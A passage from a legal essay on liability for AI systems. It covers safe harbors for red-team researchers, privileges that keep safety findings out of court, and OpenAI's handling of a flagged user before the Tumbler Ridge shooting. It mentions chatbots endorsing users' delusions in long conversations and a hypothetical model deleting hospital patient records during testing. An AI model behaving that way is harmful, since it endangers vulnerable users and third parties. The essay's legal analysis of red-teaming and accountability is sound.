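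It is less clear whether a test counts as a first use, since a company that red-teams a chatbot it plans to sell is, in a sense, already acting commercially. But a court would probably require some use beyond testing, because the defence for unreleased products would cover very little if every laboratory test counted.

Real-world tests are a harder case. Under the AI Act, a properly approved test does not count as putting a system into service, but only "within the meaning of this Regulation". The directive has its own definition of putting into service and no such exception. A patient injured while a hospital tested a new AI system under Article 60 of the AI Act could argue that the trial was the system's first commercial use. If a court agreed, the trial would count as putting the system into service under the directive, even though it would not under the AI Act.

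The exemption for open-source software also depends on whether the software is supplied commercially. A recital to the directive, reproduced by Lexaris, describes such software as open for anyone to use, modify and redistribute, and mentions its value for research and innovation. A model with published weights but a restrictive licence might not fit that description. According to a chart from IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial activity. A developer that gave a model away through an app and kept its users' data could therefore lose the exemption, much as a promotional giveaway can count as distribution in the United States.

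Safety work receives no special protection once a product is in use. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after release, unless the defect came from software the manufacturer still controlled or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. When a product's purpose is to prevent damage, courts must also take account of any failure to do so. A company could therefore find a safety filter harder to defend because it is a safety product.

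### Two research exemptions in patent law

American patent law offers some evidence of how courts treat exemptions based on purpose. A patent lets its owner sue people who make or use the invention without permission, even in a laboratory. In 1813 Justice Joseph Story wrote that Congress could not have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine merely for "philosophical experiments". Courts developed his remark into a defence for experimental use.

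The defence turned out to protect very few researchers. The physicist John Madey directed a laser laboratory at Duke University and owned patents on some of its equipment. Duke removed him as director but kept using the equipment, and he sued. The trial judge accepted that Duke's academic research could be exempt. In *Madey v. Duke University* (2002), the Federal Circuit, the court that hears patent appeals, rejected that reasoning and limited the defence to work done for amusement, idle curiosity or strictly philosophical inquiry. The court held that Duke's research served its legitimate business, which included educating students and attracting grants, and that the university's non-profit status did not make the research exempt.

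If a university's research is too close to its business to qualify, an AI company's safety research would fail the same test, because the company needs that research to decide what to sell, reassure customers and recruit scientists. A European court does not have to read the AI Act's "sole purpose" rule as strictly, but *Madey* shows that such wording might protect very little research.

Congress took a different approach for drugs. In 1984 the Federal Circuit held that a generic drug maker could not test a patented drug for regulatory approval until the patent expired. Later that year, Congress passed what is now 35 U.S.C. 271(e)(1), which permits the use of a patented invention "solely for uses reasonably related" to developing and submitting information under federal drug law. Companies can rely on it even when they are testing to make money, as long as the test is connected to the information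 a regulator needs.

The Supreme Court read this exemption broadly in *Merck v. Integra* (2005). Merck had paid scientists at the Scripps Research Institute to study compounds that might stop tumours from growing new blood vessels. Integra owned patents on related compounds, and a jury awarded it $15 million. The justices unanimously set aside the judgment. They held that the exemption can cover early laboratory experiments, including those on drugs that the company never submits for approval, if there was a reasonable basis for expecting relevant results. It does not cover basic research done without a particular drug in mind. A narrower reading would have been impractical, because researchers cannot know in advance which compounds will succeed.

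Mixed motives do not necessarily defeat the exemption either, despite the word "solely". In *AbTox v. Exitron* (1997), the Federal Circuit held that a company's other reasons for a test were irrelevant if the test was reasonably related to getting approval. A similar rule for AI could protect an evaluation reasonably related to a report that a safety law requires, even if the company also used the score in its advertising. This rule would be easier to apply than one that required courts to identify the company's main purpose, and it would cover tests that found nothing.

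The drug exemption has been hard to apply after approval. Momenta sued a competitor for using its patented method to check batches of a blood thinner already on sale. In 2012 a Federal Circuit panel thought the exemption probably applied, because the regulator required manufacturers to keep records of such tests. In 2015 another panel held that routine quality checks during commercial production were not exempt. Monitoring a released AI model would raise the same difficulty, since it can be both a legal requirement and an ordinary part of running the service.

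Drug companies also have a detailed approval process that courts can compare their experiments against. Few AI laws yet require particular test results, so "reasonably related" would be much vaguer for AI developers. A patent exemption costs the patent's owner some licence fees, whereas an exemption from liability could leave an injured person without money for medical care. Section 271(e)(1) itself does not stop patients from suing over injuries in a drug trial.

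### Safe harbors for outside testers

Outside researchers who test AI models worry instead that the developer or the government will take legal action against them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, but it is unclear exactly what the law covers. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

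*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) quotes the department's definition. Researchers must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn "primarily to promote security or safety". The definition therefore requires a sole purpose for the access but only a primary purpose for the use of the information. This is sensible because a researcher can publish a finding that both protects the public and advances the researcher's career.

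The policy protects researchers less than its wording might imply. It guides federal prosecutors, so it does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, and many dangerous behaviours of AI models do not involve a security breach. For example, a researcher who persuades a chatbot to endorse delusions may have violated only the developer's terms of service.

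Longpre and colleagues focus mainly on those terms. They report that leading AI companies prohibit independent research into most sensitive flaws and have suspended researchers' accounts without warning. As a result, they say, some researchers delay publication, share results only with friends or choose less sensitive topics, and those with contacts at a company get access more easily. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

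"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that AI companies make two promises. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from being sued if they followed the company's rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbor would protect those researchers' accounts from suspension. To keep criminals from posing as researchers, a company could let universities or non-profit organisations decide who qualifies, or it could offer suspended researchers a transparent appeal.

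Progress since then has been uneven. In August 2024 Anthropic offered rewards of up to $15,000 to invited outsiders who found ways around its safeguards. This fell short of the open access that Longpre and colleagues wanted, because Anthropic chose the testers. In January 2026 HackerOne, which connects companies with outside security researchers, published a standard safe harbor for AI research that companies can choose to adopt. The same month, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending that policymakers and developers create safe harbors.

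Lawmakers have been cautious about exempting AI research and testing. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office advised against exempting generative AI research from the federal ban on bypassing digital locks. It concluded that the obstacles researchers described came from the platforms' control over access, not from the ban. In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The recitals say the ban should not prevent legitimate red teaming that checks whether a system complies, if national law allows a defence for such work. This provision is narrow, but it removes an obstacle for testers, who might otherwise break the law by trying to produce illegal images.

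None of these measures protects a tester from lawsuits by injured third parties, because a developer can waive only its own right to sue. If an outside researcher asks a model to look for flaws in a hospital's website and the model deletes patients' records, the developer's promise not to sue would not stop the hospital from suing the researcher, nor would it determine what legal duties the researcher has. Federal prosecutors might also decline to treat the work as good-faith research if the researcher had taken no steps to avoid harm.

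This limit makes the protection easier to justify. A company that agrees not to sue its critics gives up a right that the public has little reason to protect. But someone whose records were deleted has made no such agreement and gets nothing in return.

### Keeping powerful models internal

Such safe harbors also help only with models that outsiders can use. If the law imposes heavier duties once a company sells a model, the company has a reason to keep the model in-house, where independent researchers cannot examine it.

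The strength of that reason depends on how much the sale would earn. Suppose that releasing a model would bring in $40 million of profit before any lawsuits and cause $50 million of expected harm. If victims could sue only in negligence and the company expected to pay them $30 million, it would release the model. If products liability raised the expected payments to $45 million, it would not. For a popular chatbot with much larger profits, the choice of rule would probably not affect the decision. It is more likely to matter for a model that is valuable mainly because it speeds up the company's own research.

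Keeping the model internal may also be the right result. In the example, releasing it would do more harm than good unless people other than the developer gained at least $10 million. Liability is supposed to discourage such releases. If only a few hundred employees can use the model, it cannot endorse the delusions of millions of customers.

Internal use has its own dangers. A developer's staff may give a model access to valuable code, powerful computers and the training of later models, with fewer safeguards than customers would face. The developer would probably use the model in these ways whether or not it sold it. Withholding the model from sale therefore leaves those dangers in place and removes the chance that outsiders will notice a problem.

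Negligence law still applies to internal use in the United States, but people harmed by an internal model may not know it exists. They would also have to prove carelessness from records that only the company holds. Ramakrishnan's proposed rule for malfunctions would help once they had traced the harm to the model. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors examine internal deployment as well as public products, which could reveal problems before anyone is hurt.

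A legislature could also draw the line at first use instead of first sale, as the EU directive partly does. That would cover the internal sales agent, but a court would then have to separate use from testing. An engineer may ask a new model to repair broken software both to get it fixed and to see how well the model performs, and a company could describe months of such work as a test. A more reliable sign of use would be whether the company acted on the results, for example by putting the repaired software into service.

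The European rule also has a geographical limit, because it depends on first use in the Union. A developer that confined a model to staff and computers in California could argue that the directive did not apply, and anyone the model injured would probably have to rely on negligence again.

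## Keeping safety findings out of court

A legislature could also leave liability as it is and restrict only the use of safety findings as evidence. The brother could still sue the company whose chatbot endorsed the user's delusions, but he might not be able to use the red-team report.

Rules that keep safety findings out of court vary in strength. An admissibility rule keeps a document from the jury, but the plaintiff's lawyers can still read it and use it to find other evidence. A privilege against discovery keeps it from the lawyers too, and a confidentiality rule can also stop the company from publishing it. American law uses all three kinds of rule for safety records in other fields.

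### Repairs after an injury

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using an improvement made after an injury to prove negligence, culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning, if the improvement would have made the injury less likely. A judge may still admit it for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or proving that a precaution was feasible when the company denies it (current text quoted in *Olivier v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*, M.D. La. 2022). The drafters' notes justify the rule on the grounds that a repair is not really an admission of fault and, more importantly, that the law should not discourage people from making things safer. Chao's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* observes that plaintiffs' lawyers often use the exceptions to tell jurors about a repair, hoping they will draw the forbidden conclusion anyway.

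If the developer retrains its chatbot after the attack, the brother could not use the retraining in federal court to prove that the earlier version was defective. But the rule covers only measures taken after the plaintiff's own injury, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana explained in *Thibodeaux v. Wellmate* (2016). If the developer fixed the flaw in March and an old version still in use hurt someone in April, that person could tell the jury about the fix. Developers update their models constantly, so this will happen often.

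State courts have their own versions of the rule, and in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that California's does not apply to strict products liability. It reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not risk many more lawsuits by leaving a defect in place just to keep evidence of a repair out of one case. That reasoning is persuasive for a chatbot with millions of users, and many current chatbot suits are in California's courts.

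Rule 407 gives investigations much less protection than repairs. In *Brazos River Authority v. GE Ionics* (2006, Justia), a Texas water authority sued over desalination equipment after fires at its plant and wanted the jury to see the supplier's studies of faulty components. The Fifth Circuit held that the trial judge was wrong to exclude the studies under Rule 407. An investigation does not make an accident less likely until somebody acts on it, so the rule excludes only evidence of the safety measures a company took in response. Some other courts also exclude investigations because they fear companies would otherwise not start them.

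Rule 407 is even less likely to protect an internal review finished before the injury. Pan Am employees had spent months studying the airline's safety problems when one of its planes crashed in Bali in April 1974, and their report was dated the next day. In *In re Aircrash in Bali, Indonesia* (1989), the Ninth Circuit held that the report was plainly not a response to the crash and that the jury could see it. The jury found that Pan Am's management had committed wilful misconduct in entrusting the flight to its captain, and this finding lifted a treaty limit on liability of $75,000 per passenger. A red-team report written before a chatbot's release would get no more protection from Rule 407 than Pan Am's report did.

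### A privilege for self-criticism

Some judges have protected documents in which an organisation criticises its own work. The idea comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 1970), a malpractice suit over a patient's death. The plaintiff asked for the minutes of staff meetings about the death. Doctors held such meetings in confidence to meet an accreditation body's standards, and the judge believed they would stop criticising each other's work if what they said could be used in a malpractice suit. He refused the request, giving the minutes a qualified privilege that a plaintiff could overcome by showing exceptional need. By 1995 most states had statutes protecting medical peer review, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1995).

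Companies in other industries then asked for the same privilege, and usually failed. The leading case is the Ninth Circuit's *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises, Inc.* (1992). Kevin Dowling, the first mate of a cruise ship, injured his back when he slipped, he said, on oil leaking from a fitting for mooring lines. The company gave him heavily edited excerpts from the minutes of four meetings of the ship's safety committee and withheld the rest. The jury found for the company, but the appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge should not have let the company withhold the minutes.

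The court described the conditions other judges had set for the privilege. The document must contain a critical self-analysis by the party that wants to protect it, and the public must have a strong interest in the free flow of such information. Disclosure must be likely to reduce that flow. The party must also have expected the document to stay confidential and kept it confidential.

In *Dowling*, the court held that routine reviews before an accident do not deserve this protection, because companies would carry them out anyway to avoid lawsuits and a bad reputation. As evidence, the judges noted that carmakers kept reviewing safety after a cost memorandum exposed Ford to enormous punitive damages in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981). They also thought plaintiffs needed records of such reviews to show what a company knew, whether it considered a hazard dangerous and whether it told anyone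 to fix it. A privilege for product safety reviews would put a "nearly insurmountable barrier" in front of plaintiffs seeking punitive damages. The court was more sympathetic to protecting investigations after an accident, because it thought fear of disclosure was more likely to discourage them.

The carmaker example is weaker than the court suggests, because it shows that reviews continued but not that engineers recorded their findings as frankly as before. According to the documents described earlier, Meta's lawyers advised researchers to remove damaging passages. The court also argues that companies review safety to avoid lawsuits. That argument is weaker for hazards that cost more to fix than an oil leak, though the earlier worked example shows that keeping the findings out of court may not induce a company to test either.

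Judges remain divided over whether to recognize a self-critical analysis privilege. In *Spencer Savings Bank v. Excell Mortgage Corp* (1997), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey held that federal common law contains no such privilege. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* describes a court that protected an Amtrak committee's analysis and recommendations after a workplace accident. Courts that accept the privilege have not extended it to objective data, according to an older version of the test in a 2018 opinion published by Justia.

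This unpredictability weakens the case for the privilege, because an engineer who doubts that a court will protect a report will not write more candidly. AI developers would also have trouble qualifying for it, since red teaming before a release closely resembles the routine review in *Dowling*.

### Hospital reports and the two-purpose problem

Congress gave hospitals a firmer privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A participating hospital collects information about errors and near misses in a "patient safety evaluation system" and reports it to a patient safety organisation. This is an outside body that must work with more than one provider and whose main activity must be improving the safety and quality of care. It can then look for patterns across hospitals and advise them.

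The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* protects reports, data, analyses and oral statements that a hospital prepares for, and reports to, a patient safety organisation. It also protects deliberations within the hospital's patient safety evaluation system. Plaintiffs cannot obtain this material in discovery or use it as evidence, and the public cannot get it through freedom of information laws. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses material that identifies a provider can face a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation.

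A judge may release material the Act protects for use in a criminal case after privately confirming that it contains important evidence of a crime and that this evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere. Protected material can also be disclosed if the providers it identifies agree. The Act does not protect medical records, billing records or anything the hospital keeps separately from the system, and sending copies of them to the patient safety organisation does not make them privileged.

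The hard cases concern records that serve two purposes. State law often requires hospitals to record accidents, and some hospitals put their only record of an accident into the protected system. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell*, a patient's estate asked for a nurse's report about an operation at the University of Kentucky's hospital. According to the Kentucky Supreme Court (2014), the hospital replied that the only report written after the incident was in its protected system. Justia's *Tibbs v. Circuit Court* (2014) says that information an incident report would normally contain was not privileged, and that the trial judge should review the document privately to find it.

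Only a plurality of the judges supported that opinion, and the same court retreated from its narrow reading two years later, as Horty Springer's *Baptist Health Richmond, Inc. v. Clouse* (2016) reports. The court returned to the question in December 2025, in a case about a patient's fall. The trial judge had ordered the hospital to produce its incident report and part of its root cause analysis, a study of why an error happened and how to prevent another. Jackson Kelly's *Kentucky Supreme Court Peer Review Privilege Decision re Hospital Root Cause Analysis* explains that the court protected the analysis because the hospital had prepared it for and sent it to a patient safety organisation. According to Stites & Harbison's *Kentucky Supreme Court Clarifies Privilege for Hospital Incident Reports*, the decision separates routine regulatory reporting from protected safety work.

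Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital*, an intermediate court held that the federal Act overrode this right for documents that existed only in the protected system. The Florida Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a hospital cannot shield a document by choosing where to store it (Justia, *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc*, 2017). The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October (Baker Donelson, *Peer Review Not Protected*). The federal privilege still has force in Florida, however. In a later appeal, a visitor who fell could not obtain the hospital's report (Bloomberg Law, *Florida Hospital’s Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery*, 2023).

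Another Florida dispute tested whether a protected record can have any other use. Tara Loux, a doctor suing her former employers for discrimination, wanted to see how they had treated colleagues in similar situations. In *Loux v. Baycare Medical Group* (2023), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ordered disclosure because the employers had not created the files solely for a patient safety organisation. They also used the files for internal safety analysis and peer review, which Katten's *11th Circuit Rejects Sole Purpose Argument as Basis for Denying Privilege Protections* identifies as the judge's objection. He warned that their "blanket of privilege" would stop any plaintiff like Loux from finding colleagues to compare herself with. The Eleventh Circuit found no "sole purpose" requirement in the Act, so the other uses did not matter, and it told him to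 reconsider. He then ruled that the files were privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied Access to Hospital’s Patient Safety Data* (2024).

These decisions conflict less than they appear to. A hospital can learn from its protected records, but it cannot use the programme to avoid keeping records that another law requires. The government took this position in its rules for the programme, published in the Federal Register as *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* (2008).

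The same limit would protect people harmed by AI models much less. An injured patient has a medical chart and often a state-required incident report, so hiding the hospital's later analysis still leaves the patient with a good deal of evidence. A chatbot user usually has the chat logs, but few laws require a developer to record particular test results. If Congress copied the Act for AI, a developer could keep nearly all its evaluations in the protected system without breaching any other duty. Congress would first have to decide which test records developers must keep outside the system.

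### Accident reports and confidential tips in aviation

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes. Under 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), nobody may use any part of the Board's accident report as evidence in a suit for damages arising from a matter the report mentions. The Board's regulations and the courts apply this ban to the report that gives the probable cause, but let plaintiffs use investigators' factual reports. The ban does not protect an airline's own records either. Its purpose is to keep the Board from becoming a witness for one side and to keep juries from simply adopting the Board's view.

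This approach has an advantage over the hospital privilege because the Board's findings are public and airlines can act on them. If a federal body investigated serious AI incidents, a similar rule could let it publish a frank account without deciding the victims' lawsuits.

NASA runs a separate programme that collects warnings before a crash happens. In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and soon handed it to NASA, because pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences.

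NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names before sharing reports, and the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone unless they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a mistake some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can still avoid a fine or suspension, provided that the mistake was not deliberate and the pilot has not been found in violation within the past five years. The programme limits what the regulator can do to people who file reports, but it does not stop an injured passenger from suing. The proposal for AI developers would instead protect companies against victims' claims.

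Airlines also run their own reporting programmes, and trial courts have disagreed on whether plaintiffs can obtain the reports. In 1997, a federal judge in Florida recognised a qualified privilege for such reports in litigation over an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. In 2008, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to recognise one in a suit over a Comair crash at Lexington.

### When lawyers direct the red team

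AI developers can seek to keep safety findings out of court without a new statute by asking their lawyers to direct the testing. A plaintiff cannot overcome attorney-client privilege by showing a strong need for the information, but the company can waive the privilege, and a court can apply the crime-fraud exception, as Judge Williams did to Meta.

Courts disagree about when attorney-client privilege protects communications that serve both a legal and a business purpose. In *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2014), a former employee accused a military contractor of fraud and asked for the records of its internal investigation. The trial judge ordered disclosure because federal rules required the company to investigate anyway. The D.C. Circuit reversed, holding that the privilege applied if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation. The Ninth Circuit applied a stricter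 test in *In re Grand Jury* (2021), a dispute about tax documents, protecting a communication only if its primary purpose was legal advice. It left open whether a communication can have more than one primary purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding which test applies.

If a developer's general counsel orders a red-team exercise to assess legal risk, and managers also use it to set the launch date, the report has a good chance of being privileged under the D.C. Circuit's test and a weaker chance under the Ninth Circuit's. But most injury claims arise under state law, so state privilege rules will usually apply.

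In *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke advise companies to test on two separate tracks. Ordinary testers would look for performance problems, while a different team, preferably hired by outside lawyers, would look for legal risks. They take the idea from litigation over a data breach at Target, which ran parallel investigations. A court protected the one that lawyers had directed. Their advice would be hard to apply to a test of whether a chatbot endorses delusions, because the same result concerns engineers, doctors and lawyers.

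Even a successful claim of privilege protects only the communication. Eichen and colleagues note that opposing lawyers can still question employees about the facts, including facts they learned only from a privileged report. The brother's lawyers could therefore ask an engineer under oath whether the chatbot had endorsed delusions in testing.

Copyright suits against OpenAI have produced the closest rulings so far. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025) reported that in October 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected most of the company's privilege claims over the disputed documents. Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* describes one of them, a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs made after in-house lawyers had told staff to work together on copyright compliance. The judge treated it as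 a business document. She also ordered OpenAI to produce most of the disputed messages about model safety and training, but let it withhold passages that repeated legal advice. She examined each message separately in one Slack channel created at the general counsel's direction.

A red team's raw results are also essentially a list of prompts and outputs, so this ruling suggests involving a lawyer often won't protect them. But a magistrate judge made the ruling in a copyright case, and better labelling might have helped OpenAI.

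A company can also lose the privilege by using its lawyers' advice as a defence. Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) describes a ruling that OpenAI had waived privilege over its reasons for deleting datasets of pirated books. Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved* reports that in February 2026 a judge let OpenAI keep its lawyers' communications confidential, distinguishing denying wrongdoing from relying on legal advice. A developer sued over an injury could probably deny that it was careless without disclosing its lawyers' files, but if it told the jury that its red team had found the model safe, it would find it much harder to withhold the rest of the red team's work.

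The greatest harm from relying on this privilege may be to safety. Eichen and colleagues warn that sharing even a summary with a regulator or the public can waive protection for related documents, and they consider it safest to disclose nothing. They also advise companies to show the findings to as few people as possible. This is sensible legal advice, but it keeps findings from some people who could use them, including engineers on other teams and researchers at other developers.

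### Does protection lead to more reporting?

Little evidence shows that keeping safety records out of court makes anyone safer. Harvard Wiki's *The Exploding Pinto* says that no data exist to test the main assumption behind Rule 407, that people will make fewer repairs if juries can hear about them. vLex's *§ 13.02 Rationale* adds that most non-lawyers have probably never heard of the rule. This objection is weaker for AI developers, whose lawyers certainly know the rule. Harvard Wiki's *Locking the Barn Door* says that Maine and Rhode Island adopted the opposite rule. Those states would be a natural place to look for an effect on repairs.

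In 2001 Denmark began to require air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, kept the reports confidential and promised not to punish those who filed them. Peter Nørbjerg, who worked for the country's air traffic company, wrote in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) that reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, but the law also made it an offence not to report, so the figures do not show how much of the increase came from the protection and how much from the new duty. More reports also do not necessarily mean fewer accidents.

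In American hospitals, fear of lawsuits does not seem to be the main obstacle to reporting harm. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a study by the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, covered Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. Reviewers identified harm from the patients' medical records, then asked the hospitals for any incident reports about it. Staff had not reported 86% of the cases, mostly because they did not think they had to report that kind of event. A privilege would not correct that mistake. The patients left hospital just before the rules under the 2005 Act took effect, so the study cannot show whether the Act later helped.

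A later hospital survey from the same office, published in 2019, found that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that 80% of those said its feedback had helped prevent future errors. These hospitals were judging a programme they had chosen to join, and the survey did not compare their accident rates with those of other hospitals. The results are modest evidence that a protected channel can be useful, but the benefit may come from the expert feedback rather than the legal privilege.

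From 2001, the University of Michigan's health system instead told patients about errors and offered compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) compared the years before and after the change. New lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month for every 100,000 patient visits, and new claims of all kinds fell from 7.03 to 4.52. Malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan in the later years, so the programme may not explain the whole decline. But the results are hard to reconcile with the view that admitting mistakes always makes an organisation worse off.

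Kierans and colleagues make a similar argument for AI. They cite research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said good records of risk management could reduce nuclear operators' liability. Opinions about nuclear operators are weak evidence about AI developers, whose records may show that they launched a model despite a warning.

None of these studies measured how a privilege affects a company's decision to investigate its own product before selling it. The Danish evidence is the most favourable to protection, but it concerns individual employees who feared punishment. An AI developer could give its engineers similar protection without a change in the law by promising not to discipline anyone for reporting a flaw.

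### One report under four rules

Suppose the developer's red team holds 200 long conversations with the chatbot before release, and the chatbot endorses a delusion in 30 of them. The transcripts and this count are the raw results. In its analysis, the team explains that the safety training weakens as a conversation grows longer. It recommends delaying the launch by a month for more training, but a senior manager decides to launch on time. The table shows what each rule would probably keep from the brother.

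| Part of the record | Rule 407 | Self-critical analysis, if the court accepts it | A law like the Patient Safety Act | Red teaming directed by lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw results | Nothing | Nothing, because they are objective data | Everything, unless the company keeps them separately | Possibly the report, but not the facts |
| Analysis | Nothing | Possibly all of it | Everything the company reports | Probably, if its purpose was mainly legal |
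| Recommendation to delay | Nothing | Possibly all of it | Everything the company reports | Only if it is part of legal advice |
| Launch decision | Nothing | Nothing | Probably nothing, because it is a business decision | Only passages that repeat legal advice |

The aviation statute would protect none of these records, since it applies only to the Board's own reports.

How much the brother loses depends on which parts are missing. With the raw results and the launch decision, he could show that the company had seen the chatbot endorse delusions and launched it anyway. His own experts could explain why 30 failures in 200 conversations were alarming. That might be enough to prove negligence, although interpreting thousands of pages of transcripts would be expensive. The recommendation matters most for punitive damages, because it shows that someone told the manager to wait.

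If the raw test results were privileged too, a plaintiff would have to recreate the tests, and he couldn't do that if the company had withdrawn the model or never released it.

A privilege can also let a developer cite the tests that went well and withhold the ones that went badly. OpenAI defended itself in *Raine* by citing its testing, and most developers would want to do the same. Under attorney-client privilege, a company that reveals the favourable half of a report risks having to reveal the rest. Under the Patient Safety Act, however, permitted disclosures do not waive the privilege. A legislature that copied the Act for AI should therefore require a developer that relies on any of its testing to disclose the related findings.

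Courts have the most reason to exclude the recommendation, because engineers are most likely to soften a warning there. The plaintiff could still use the facts and the company's final decision as evidence. But a blanket exclusion would treat a manager who ignored a clear warning the same as one who never received it, though the first is more blameworthy. Courts could instead exclude the recommendation only if the company followed it. A developer that delayed the launch and retrained the model as recommended could then be candid about the remaining danger, while one that ignored its red team would have to explain why. However, the judge would have to compare the recommendation with what the company did, probably by reviewing the records in private, and companies might write modest recommendations that were easy to follow.

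The public, as well as the brother, has an interest in these findings. If one chatbot endorses delusions in long conversations, others probably do too, and their developers, doctors and users would benefit from knowing. A rule limiting admissibility lets the company publish the findings or give them to a regulator without creating an exhibit for the plaintiff. A privilege that depends on secrecy discourages such disclosure. California's SB 53 already exempts the incident reports it requires from public records requests but does not make them privileged in a lawsuit. A legislature that wanted more candour could instead require developers to publish a safe version of their findings and limit only how plaintiffs may use the engineers' recommendations.

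## When safety work creates a duty

A rule that keeps a red-team report from the jury is meant for cases in which the victim is suing over something else, such as the sale of a dangerous chatbot. But some victims sue over the safety work itself. For example, a developer's monitor may flag a dangerous user and the developer fail to act. If a legislature exempted safety work from liability, these victims would lose their most direct claim.

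### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 and that human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned her but did not report her, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. After the shooting, when her name became public, the company discovered that she had used a second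 account, despite a system meant to catch banned users who return. O'Leary added that OpenAI had since made its reporting criteria more flexible and that, under the new criteria, it would report the account it banned in June 2025.

The plaintiffs' version is more damaging. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reports their allegation that OpenAI's investigators thought the conversations "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Complaints filed in September also allege that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the head of that team had no part in the decision and that public relations did not influence it. Nobody disputes that OpenAI flagged, reviewed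 and banned the account without telling the police.

By November OpenAI faced 41 suits before Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley in the federal court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs include survivors, victims' families, the school district and the province, which also wants OpenAI to pay for a new school, according to Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*. OpenAI has asked the judge to dismiss the suits, and it also argues that they belong in Canada because the police officers, school officials and mental-health providers who could testify about causation are there, beyond the reach of a California subpoena (MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026)). The judge plans to hear that argument on December 17. On December 3 she ordered the release of the chat logs with narrow redactions, but she has not decided whether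 OpenAI owed the victims any duty.

### Negligent undertaking

American tort law does not generally require people to rescue strangers or to stop other people's crimes. But under the doctrine of negligent undertaking, a person who sets out to protect somebody, even for free, can be liable for doing it carelessly.

The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an earlier edition of the summary that contains the sale requirement, sets out the rule in two sections. Section 323 applies when the injured person is the one the defendant undertook to help, and section 324A applies when it is a third party. In either case the plaintiff must prove that the defendant undertook to provide a service, should have recognised it as necessary for someone's protection, and caused physical harm by failing to take reasonable care.

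The plaintiff must also prove at least one of the following:

- The defendant's carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The harm happened because someone relied on the defendant's service.
- The defendant had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victim. This option exists only under section 324A.

The Restatement (Third) keeps this structure in sections 42 and 43 but specifies that the risk must be greater than it would have been without the undertaking. A broken lighthouse like the one in *Indian Towing* can meet that condition, because a captain who relies on the lighthouse may sail closer to the rocks than he would if there were none.

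A monitor that misses a threat usually leaves people no worse off, because few people take more risks on the assumption that OpenAI is watching its users. In *Paz v. State of California* (2000), an injured motorcyclist sued companies that had agreed to install traffic signals at an intersection but had not yet done so. The California Supreme Court held that the delay had not made the intersection more dangerous. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's silence left the people of Tumbler Ridge in no more danger than if it had never monitored anyone. The plaintiffs could argue that the ban increased the danger by leading Van Rootselaar to hide her plans, but they would need evidence that it did.

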